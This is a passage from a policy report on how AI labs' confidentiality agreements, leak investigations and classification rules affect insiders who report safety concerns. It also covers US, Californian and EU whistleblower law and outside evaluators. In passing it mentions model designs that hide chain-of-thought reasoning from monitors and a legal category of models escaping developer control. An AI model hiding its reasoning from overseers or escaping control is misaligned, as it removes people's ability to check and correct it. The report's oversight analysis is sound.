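A lab's confidentiality agreements and its treatment of suspected leakers affect how likely an inside observer is to speak up. Labs write these agreements and investigate leaks mainly to protect trade secrets. But the same rules apply to someone who sells a training recipe and someone who tells a journalist about a failed safety test, because both disclosures are unauthorised, whatever the motive.

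### What staff sign

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to share information that the company treats as secret, normally even after she leaves, but it does not stop her from criticising the company. A non-disparagement agreement forbids such criticism, even if it is true and based on public information. Companies usually ask for one when somebody leaves, in return for severance pay. Equity terms determine when an employee's shares vest, meaning they become hers to keep, and whether the company can later cancel them or stop her selling them. These terms can make it very expensive to break either agreement.

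Suppose an engineer who has left Marram, a fictional lab, tells a radio interviewer that the company rushes its safety tests. If she gives no details, she has probably broken a non-disparagement agreement but not a confidentiality agreement. If she sends the test scores to a regulator, she breaks the confidentiality agreement unless a statute overrides it, as several do for reports to government. If Marram's equity terms let it cancel vested shares for either breach, the interview alone could cost her several years' pay.

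Companies do enforce non-disparagement agreements. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook (now Meta), signed one in 2017 as part of her severance. In March 2025 an emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting her memoir about the company, without deciding whether the book was accurate.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose argument against secret AI projects is covered earlier in this report, had left the month before without signing. He expected to lose about $1.7 million, which he estimated was 85% of his family's net worth.

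Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said the provision should not have been in any document and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company papers with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity, and exit letters that gave people 60 days to sign if they wanted to keep theirs. The signature doesn't prove he had read the clause, but the papers show that the threat was not confined to one letter. OpenAI could also bar former staff from the occasional events at which employees of a private company can sell their shares.

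Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo kept his equity. The company also released former employees from their non-disparagement terms, unless the terms were mutual.

Because confidentiality agreements stayed in force, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published the "Right to Warn" letter in June. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories called OpenAI reckless but offered few details. Confidentiality agreements may have kept them from saying more, or they may have had few details to give.

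In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive the payments the law offers whistleblowers. OpenAI replied that its policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The complaint was more serious than the original scandal in one respect, because it concerned reports to government as well as public criticism.

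Altman said OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity. If so, the threat of cancellation was enough to get people to sign. It is not known how many stayed silent because of that threat. Since the agreement was secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who didn't criticize the company had no complaints or had signed away the right to make them.

### What the companies promise now

Employment contracts are private, so outsiders rely mostly on the companies' public commitments. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since published the narrower policy described earlier.

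Some departing Anthropic employees also signed non-disparagement agreements with their severance packages. The company acknowledged this in July 2024, said it had dropped the practice, and told those people they were free to raise safety concerns. In version 2.2 of its scaling policy, Anthropic promised that no such clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns in public or from disclosing the clause.

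Google and Meta publish general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation, but these were not written with AI risks in mind. xAI stated in its 2025 risk framework that employees could report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, but gave little detail. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had held some of its British researchers to non-compete agreements of up to a year. These agreements slow the spread of algorithmic insights to rivals without restricting what researchers may say in public.

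When a company publishes its policy, a worried employee and her lawyer can read it without asking for a copy, which might attract attention.

### Dismissals in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information. Aschenbrenner had worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control very advanced AI. Izmailov worked on reasoning and spent some time on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the dismissals came after an internal power struggle and describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined a failed attempt to remove CEO Sam Altman.

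Aschenbrenner denies leaking anything. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he says he shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In a podcast interview in June 2024, he said he had removed the sensitive parts, and that OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it would have only warned him if he had not earlier sent board members a memo about its weak security. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. Izmailov has said little in public.

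The dispute is partly about what counts as a secret. Aschenbrenner could have broken a rule by sharing a document even if sharing it did no harm. To judge his dismissal, an outsider would need to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for sharing similar drafts, and the company hasn't published that.

Meta dismissed a larger number of employees. In February 2025 it said it had dismissed about 20 for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. It said its policies forbid leaks "no matter the intent". The dismissals followed press stories about unannounced products and Mark Zuckerberg's remarks at staff meetings. Meta did not name the employees, so the public has only the company's account.

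### Three safety researchers in 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety. Their dispute with the company concerned the design of its models, one of its most valuable secrets.

Current AI systems write out their reasoning as they work, in a "chain of thought" that researchers can read for signs of bad behaviour. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a design change at OpenAI that lets a model think for longer before writing each piece of text. This seems to make the model more capable, but it may leave people less of its reasoning to read. Balesni and Korbak led an influential 2025 paper on why companies should keep this reasoning visible.

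Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account of what happened next. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt before he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

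Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information published a story about the new technique in OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Security officers asked the three researchers, among others, to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt and the three researchers all deny being the source. A week later OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

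The three safety researchers OpenAI fired say the company gave them different reasons. It told Korbak that he had dealt with an outside organisation through unapproved channels. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). It told Balesni that he had spoken too much to outside safety groups, and Wang that she had opened an executive's email. Wang says OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and had ignored her request to remove it. She also says that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes. None of the three received a written explanation.

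OpenAI says all three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders said that the investigation had found a serious breach beyond anything in the researchers' open letter, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman told the Journal that using Signal was not approved but was not the only reason for the dismissals, and that the company did not object to Wang's access to the inbox itself. This leaves it unclear what Wang did wrong.

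The company may be withholding a good reason. Employers have legal and ethical grounds for keeping personnel matters private, and describing a leak in detail can make it worse. But a company that had punished dissent would probably issue much the same statement, so the statement is weak evidence either way. Understanding AI makes a similar point about the staff who remain, who may have to decide whether to raise a concern of their own without being able to check whether the stated reasons were the real ones. An independent reviewer with access to the investigation file could report whether the breach was serious without describing the secret, but the board would have to want such a review.

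### Tracing a source

In February 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff used a special version of ChatGPT to find leakers. They gave it a published article, and it searched internal documents, chats and emails for the same information and suggested who could have seen it. There is no public information on whether it has caught anyone.

The method is powerful when one person leaks repeatedly. Suppose each of three articles draws on a different document that 300 of Marram's 2,000 staff could open. If the three groups with access are unrelated, about 45 people besides the source could have opened the first two documents, and about seven could have opened all three. Real access lists overlap more because the same senior staff see many documents, so more suspects would remain, most of them innocent.

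The RAND benchmark by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues includes several other ways to prevent or trace leaks. At ISL1, staff sign agreements covering insights and closely related "design and evaluation artifacts", which could include safety test results. At ISL3, members of a compartment sign further agreements that set out the consequences of sharing its contents with other compartments. A member of ALPINE who told Dr. Chen about a worry over ALPINE's latest training run could be breaking that agreement, even if the worry never left the company.

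ISL4 makes tracing more precise through the marked copies and canary traps (slightly altered versions) described earlier. With two possible wordings at each of nine places in a document, a lab can make 512 different versions, enough to give each of 300 readers a unique one. If a newspaper quotes one altered passage, the lab can narrow the suspects to about 150, and with three passages it can narrow them to about 38. In a compartment of 12, four altered passages can identify one person.

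ISL4 also adds review of papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive insights. An insider-risk team combines records of building entry, travel and unusual meetings with the content and metadata of communications. Staff may not share insights through any mobile messaging service, even an encrypted one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include no exception for reports of danger in any of these measures, although the reporting channels they require at ISL2 would presumably count as authorised.

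| Measure | Would it catch a spy? | Would it catch a dissenter? | What could tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartment agreements | Rarely, since a spy already expects to break the law | Yes, if she takes a worry outside the compartment | Nothing, unless the agreement exempts reports of danger |
| Marked copies and planted variants | Only if the stolen copy comes to light | Yes, if a newspaper quotes her document | Where the copy turns up |
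| Review of publications | No, since a spy submits nothing | It would stop or delay her public warning | A reviewer who has to give written reasons |
| Monitoring of communications | Sometimes, if the spy uses company systems or changes habits | Often, if she contacts a regulator or journalist | Who received the information |

Marks, planted variants and article-matching software work best when someone publishes the leaked material. A foreign intelligence service keeps stolen material secret, so these tools are better at catching people who talk to the press than at catching spies. They would not have helped with the hidden recorder, which OpenAI found the day before it dismissed the three researchers. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting it, was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried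 to recruit him for an AI venture.

Monitoring employees' communications can reveal too much about dissenters. If one employee in 10,000 is a spy and one in 100 privately contacts an outsider about safety, software that detects both equally well will flag 100 dissenters for every spy. The security team can usually tell them apart by the recipient, since a spy writes to a foreign official and a dissenter to a regulator. But the team then learns which employees have written to a regulator, which an employer should not know.

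A lab could have an outside lawyer, answerable to the board, read the flagged messages first and pass on only those containing technical secrets sent to a rival or a foreign state. American prosecutors use a similar arrangement, called a filter team, when they seize files that may include privileged legal advice. Outside review would be slower, and cases like Greenblatt's would still be hard, because he was neither a competitor nor a regulator, and OpenAI had approved some of the contact.

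Publication review comes closest to separating technical methods from warnings about risk, because a person reads the text, but the reviewer can also remove something merely because it is embarrassing. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish, and that people writing about the risks of advanced AI felt a "chilling effect". In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important papers about generative AI. A fixed delay is fairer than a veto because the warning is still published, though possibly after the release it concerned.

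### What most leaks contain

The companies' best argument is that leaks usually reveal product plans, pay, reorganisations or technical methods, and very seldom a hidden danger. Meta's dismissals fit this description. Such leaks cost money, and American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that ignored leaks could weaken its own claims in court. Anthropic, which went public on 19 November 2026 according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*, now also has to control information that could move its share price. Meta's rule about intent is easier to defend than it sounds, because any leaker can claim afterwards that they acted for the public good.

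Leaks can also create dangers. Pachocki called The Information's report on Astra confused, but he worried that it could start an industry-wide race to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. Balesni and Korbak feared the same outcome. If competitors learned from the leak that the technique worked, it may now be harder to get companies to agree not to use it.

Nobody has published a count of what leaks contain. A researcher could take 200 articles about AI companies that rely on anonymous insiders and sort them by whether they mainly reveal products, business affairs or dangers. If only ten concerned dangers, the companies would be right about most leaks, but those ten would still be the ones that mattered for oversight. An investigation that treated all 200 alike would save the company the work of distinguishing between them, but it would harm the sources for those ten.

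### Evidence of a chilling effect

The best evidence on confidentiality agreements comes from outside AI. Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied what happened after some American states barred those that hide unlawful conduct at work. In online reviews, workers rated their employers lower after the change, and more of them described harassment. Some had evidently been holding back, even though the reviews were anonymous. An AI researcher whose warning would identify her probably has more reason to hold back. But the laws covered harassment and similar misconduct, which most workers can recognise, so the result may not carry over to a disputed safety test.

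The evidence from the labs is mainly testimony. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups and to raise safety concerns. In their open letter, reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three researchers say that staff could previously disagree openly and were encouraged to consult independent safety organisations. The three have an interest in this account, although their description of past openness counts in OpenAI's favour. Before his dismissal, Korbak had written publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

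Many staff have spoken despite the risk. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang counted 1,386 signatures on the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, including her own, and guessed that this was 8% to 10% of everyone at the frontier labs. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that at least four senior figures left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week in February 2026, some with public criticism. David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, resigned in September and criticised the company in The Atlantic, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). In late November, nearly two months after the dismissals, Axios cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal safety debates at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape.

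These people had protection that a lone dissenter lacks, because they had signed with a thousand others, had already resigned, or stayed anonymous. A chilling effect could therefore leave the number of public warnings unchanged while reducing the concerns that current staff raise inside the company under their own names, which are the warnings most likely to stop a mistake in time. Outsiders can't see that loss, but OpenAI could look for it by comparing the number of named internal concerns per hundred staff in the months before and after October 2026.

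Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic shows that speaking out can mean giving up equity even without a threat from the company. He resigned publicly in September 2026 after four months there, warning that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Anthropic's six-month wait is an ordinary term, and he lost shares he had not yet earned, whereas OpenAI's old agreements put at risk shares that people already owned. But an employee with far more to lose could easily decide to wait, and a dangerous model might come out in the meantime.

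The sacrifice made Coxon more believable because he could no longer profit from talking up Anthropic's technology, though he still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, so his warning was about the direction of the whole industry rather than anything the company had hidden. His case therefore shows little about whether confidentiality agreements conceal wrongdoing.

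A written rule on outside contacts would remove some of the fear with little downside. The three dismissed researchers asked OpenAI for one so that nobody would have to guess the limits. Anthropic adopted such a rule in the autumn of 2026, when it agreed to give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. It told employees to share information with METR's staff, except for categories it considered especially likely to leak. These include model architectures, where Balesni and Korbak saw the danger.

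## The law on reporting concerns, with and without secret classification

A lab can change its own rule on outside contacts at any time, but it cannot change the statutes that override its confidentiality agreements. Each statute protects only certain people, and only when they report certain subjects to certain recipients.

Suppose Joan Pereira, an engineer at Marram in California, maintains the computers that run its safety tests. Marram has publicly promised not to release a model that scores above 20% on its biological-weapons test. Its published report lists the newest model's score as 18%, but Pereira has seen a log showing 31%. She can tell her manager without breaking her confidentiality agreement. Who else she may tell, and whether Marram may fire her for telling them, depends largely on whether the company has broken a law.

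### A lawyer and the securities regulator

The log may contain trade secrets, so Pereira's safest first step is probably to see a lawyer. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to an attorney, or to a federal, state or local official, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (GovInfo). She could also include the log in a sealed court filing.

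According to a summary by PolicyRisk, employers have to mention this immunity in confidentiality contracts, and an employer that doesn't can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee. The immunity extends to contractors and consultants but doesn't excuse unauthorised access. If Pereira had opened the log with a colleague's password, Marram could still pursue her for that. Marram could also dismiss her, because the immunity only stops trade-secret claims. It doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety researchers.

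A broader Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, Rule 21F-17, forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's agreements relied on the same rule.

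If Marram showed the false 18% to investors, Pereira could report it to the SEC as possible fraud. She could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceeded $1 million. At a private company, the main federal protection against retaliation starts only once the employee has reported to the SEC. At listed companies, which have included Anthropic since November, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects staff who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress.

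All this requires a falsehood that investors would care about. A forged weapons score might qualify, but a poorly designed test would not if Marram described it accurately.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, called "large frontier developers", must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they may not make materially false statements about those risks.

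These duties help Pereira because California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government agency, or to someone at the company with the power to correct it. She needs reasonable cause to believe that Marram broke the law, and the log gives her that. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, calls this the first time employees have been able to correct such statements, although only to government bodies.

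It is less clear whether the law would protect Pereira if she reported a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 gives that protection only to "covered employees". The Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines them as those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". One such incident is the theft of model weights that leads to a loss of property. LawAI therefore thinks the definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only specialists in catastrophic risk. Pereira maintains the test computers but doesn't judge the results, so a court might have to decide whether she is covered.

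An earlier version of California's AI law protected employees generally, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed this protection. The final wording ties legal protection to a person's job. If Marram gave responsibility for safety incidents to a team of 15, fewer people might be able to safely report a danger that breaks no law, even if all 300 observers could still read the test results.

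The danger itself must also be very large. A "catastrophic risk" has to threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision;
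- by escaping its developer's or user's control.

Pereira's concern fits the first of these, but she would have to use a score on a question set to form a reasonable view about casualties. LawAI points out that a foreseeable risk of 49 deaths would not meet the threshold, and that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however much harm it does.

Covered employees at a large developer also get an anonymous internal channel. Under the statute's staff rules (also on FindLaw), the company must send the person who reported a concern a monthly update and show the reports to its officers and directors every quarter, excluding any whom a report accuses. This gives the board a record that managers can't easily suppress. But LawAI notes that the law doesn't forbid the company from working out who wrote a report, and if only six people had opened Pereira's log, Marram could quickly identify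 the reporter.

If Marram dismissed her after a protected report, she would have to show that the report was probably a contributing factor. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This shift of the burden helps employees because employers usually control the evidence. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes OpenAI's dismissal of a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. An outsider can't tell who is right, and ordinarily the employee has to prove her case.

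The state's maximum penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per violation. A court can award damages and legal fees and order the company to reinstate a dismissed employee while the case continues, so a lawsuit would be a greater threat to Marram.

SB 53 does not expressly protect public disclosure, even of an imminent danger, and it does not protect contractors, whom labs often hire to test models. LawAI also doubts that the "federal authority" to whom covered employees may report includes members of Congress. California's general law protects people who give information about lawbreaking to a public body that is holding an inquiry, so testifying at a Senate hearing would be safer than writing to a senator. Even so, *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, relays an allegation, untested in court, that Meta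 dismissed two employees who had anonymously helped a Senate inquiry.

### Dangers that break no law

If Marram had never published a score or promised a limit, and its framework did not require this test, releasing a model that scored 31% might be lawful. Pereira would have no clear protection for telling California's Attorney General about the release unless she were a covered employee, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, report that the office was hiring an AI expert, which would at least help it understand the complaint.

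A colleague in New York would be better protected, because the state's law covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, including serious harm to one person, even if no law was broken.

Federal law protects government employees who report dangers on that standard, but protections for private employees usually cover only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body.

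The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, would close much of this gap. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law, a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a weakness that could let foreigners steal AI technology. Under the bill, the OpenAI staff who worried about the company's shared code store could have complained to the government without having to show that anyone had broken the law.

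According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill would let staff report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and a worker who suffered retaliation could win her job back with double back pay. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill covers former employees and independent contractors but offers whistleblowers no financial reward. The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration clauses to keep these disputes out of court.

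Grassley's bill was still pending in Congress on 5 November 2026. He and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June. In late September he tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The defence bill also faces a difficult passage, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January lapse, so supporters of Grassley's bill may have to start again under the new Democratic majorities.

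Another bill could weaken the protection that staff in California already have. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would bar state rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Without those rules, Pereira could no longer report Marram for breaking them, and she would need an equivalent federal ban on false statements. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is reworking it to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

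### The same log in Europe

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, former staff and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. LawAI considers it a weakness that California's law does not mention relatives, because couples in the Bay Area often both work in AI.

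If Pereira worked in Marram's Paris office, she could go to a public authority without telling the company first. She could also go to the press in some circumstances, for example if she had reported the matter to an authority and the authority had taken no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. She could go to the press without first reporting to an authority if she had reasonable grounds to believe the public faced an imminent or manifest danger. Trade-secret law would not stop her if she reasonably thought the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

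The directive still requires a breach of European law. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so hiding the 31% would probably be a breach if Marram sold the model in Europe. A model kept for the company's own research might fall outside the Act. Pereira could write to the European Commission's AI Office from California, but she would probably struggle to use the directive to challenge a dismissal in the United States.

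The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive leaves national rules on classified information in place.

### Inside a classified project

Suppose instead that Marram adapts its model for an American intelligence agency. The government gives clearances to 40 employees, including Pereira, and the contract makes the test results classified. The classification changes her position far more than the clearance does. If Marram had only vetted the team to an equivalent standard, without handling government secrets, all the laws above would still apply.

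Pereira can no longer show the log to a lawyer who lacks a clearance and permission to see it. The California Attorney General has no automatic right to see it either. SB 53 excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, although she could argue that hiding a test result from the agency was not lawful.

Federal law also lets her report to the agency's inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct there, or to the inspector general for the intelligence agencies as a whole. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor who wants to tell Congress about an "urgent concern" reports it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass it on accurately, she may contact the committees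 herself, after notifying the agency and following its instructions for handling the secrets.

An urgent concern must involve a serious problem, abuse or breach of law in an intelligence activity, and policy disagreements do not count. A false score on a model built for the agency would probably qualify. Pereira's worry that Marram's commercial model was unsafe probably would not, even if she learned of the problem in the same building.

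In one respect the classified project gives her more protection. In 2018 Congress barred retaliation against intelligence contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which is close to the standard Grassley wants for all AI staff. But the law covers only reports to listed officials and the intelligence committees, not to the contractor's own managers. The president enforces it, and it gives her no right to sue. Contractors on other federal work, such as a Pentagon logistics system, can report similar dangers and eventually take their case to court.

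The law also forbids officials to withdraw a clearance in retaliation for a lawful report. Pereira could appeal within the agency and then ask for review by a panel of inspectors general. But the reviewers must defer heavily to the agency's view of the security risk, and since a 1988 Supreme Court decision, courts have rarely examined the reasons for withdrawing a clearance. Marram could also simply move her off the contract. Unless another employer or agency sponsored her, she would then lose her access without any official revoking it.

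Telling a journalist would be a crime. Under the Espionage Act, wilfully giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it carries up to ten years in prison per count, and courts have not accepted a public-interest defence. Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor, received a sentence of more than five years in 2018 for sending the press a single report on Russian election interference. In the ordinary company, Pereira would risk losing her job and shares and being sued. Criminal charges would be unlikely, because federal trade-secret theft requires an intent to benefit someone economically.

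| Question | Ordinary company in California | Cleared team on an intelligence contract |
|---|---|---|
| Which lawyer may see the log? | Any lawyer, to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Only one cleared and authorised to see it |
| Which officials may she tell? | The Attorney General, the SEC or another agency with authority over the violation | The agency's inspector general or the one for all intelligence agencies |
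| May she tell Congress? | Safest at a formal inquiry, or about securities fraud at a listed company | Yes, through the intelligence committees, usually after an inspector general |
| Is a danger that breaks no law enough? | Only for covered employees, and only above SB 53's threshold | Yes, if it is substantial and specific |
| What if she tells the press? | No clear protection, so she risks her job, shares and a lawsuit | Up to ten years in prison for each count |
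| Who decides whether the employer retaliated? | A court, with the burden partly on the company | Officials in the executive branch |

### How the intelligence channels have worked

Cleared staff gain designated people to hear their concerns, but they can no longer go elsewhere if those people fail. Much therefore depends on how well the channels work in practice.

In 2002 three retired NSA officials and a congressional aide complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that the agency was wasting large sums on a failing surveillance programme. Thomas Drake, who still worked there, supplied evidence. The inspector general agreed that the agency was using its resources inefficiently. In 2007 the FBI searched the homes of all five while looking for the source of the New York Times story on warrantless surveillance, but none of them was the source. In 2010 prosecutors charged Drake with ten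 felonies over classified material. They dropped all ten the next year in return for a guilty plea to a misdemeanour. A former senior official in the inspector general's office later alleged that the office had helped to expose Drake to investigators.

The channel eventually worked for a complaint filed in August 2019, in which an intelligence official reported that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence held it back past the seven-day limit after the Justice Department advised that the president's conduct was not an intelligence activity. The inspector general then told the committees that a complaint existed, and they received it in late September, more than six weeks after the official filed it. The House impeached Trump in December, and he dismissed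 the inspector general the following April.

Evidence about ordinary complaints is scarcer. In 2018 The Daily Beast described an unpublished review of 190 complaints of reprisal at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had upheld one, after 742 days. Many of the others may have been unfounded, but the agencies were judging complaints against themselves, so the figure is weak evidence of how many were. Inspectors general also have less job security than they once seemed to have. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, in one night in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

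Reaching a member of Congress may not be enough either. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, learned about the warrantless surveillance programme in 2003. He wrote to the vice president that he could not evaluate it because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. A senator who learned that a classified model had scored 31% on a weapons test could be in the same position, unless the committee had a cleared expert who could explain how much the score mattered.

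These cases suggest that how well the channels work depends on who is hiding the result. If Marram deceives its government customer, the inspector general can demand records, and the agency has good reason to want the truth. Pereira might do better in that case than at an ordinary company where the Attorney General had never heard of the test. If the agency and the company both want the model in use, she has to rely on an inspector general whom the president can dismiss, and she can't go to a court or a newspaper. The channels work worst in Kokotajlo's scenario, in which the White House has already approved the secret project.

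The choice of what to classify therefore matters more to internal oversight than the clearances do. The executive order on classification forbids classifying information to conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, and it lets cleared staff challenge a decision to classify. When Marram negotiates the contract, it could ask the agency to classify the dangerous detail in test reports but not the scores and decisions. If the agency agreed, Pereira could discuss the gap between 18% and 31% with her own lawyer.

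## Can outside evaluators and auditors replace inside observers?

Pereira, the Marram engineer who saw the 31% score, would have an easier choice if someone from outside the company already worked in the same office, could open the same log and had the right to publish a conclusion about it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to bring in such people, known as embedded evaluators, who come from an outside body and work inside a lab with access to its systems and records. If they noticed as much as staff do, a lab could drastically shorten its access lists and lose little oversight.

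### What has begun

By the end of November 2026, only some of the outside checks on offer had started.

| Arrangement | Status | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | Published in August | About 1,300 agent transcripts and the agents' messages |
| METR at Anthropic | Under way since October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Announced on 16 November | Selected models, records and staff |
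| White House accord | Signed on 29 September, voluntary | Whatever each company agrees to show |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual audits start in 2028 | Nothing yet |
| California's AB 1405 | A measure about auditors, not labs | Nothing directly |

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outside evaluators access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and broad access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs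 permission to publish.

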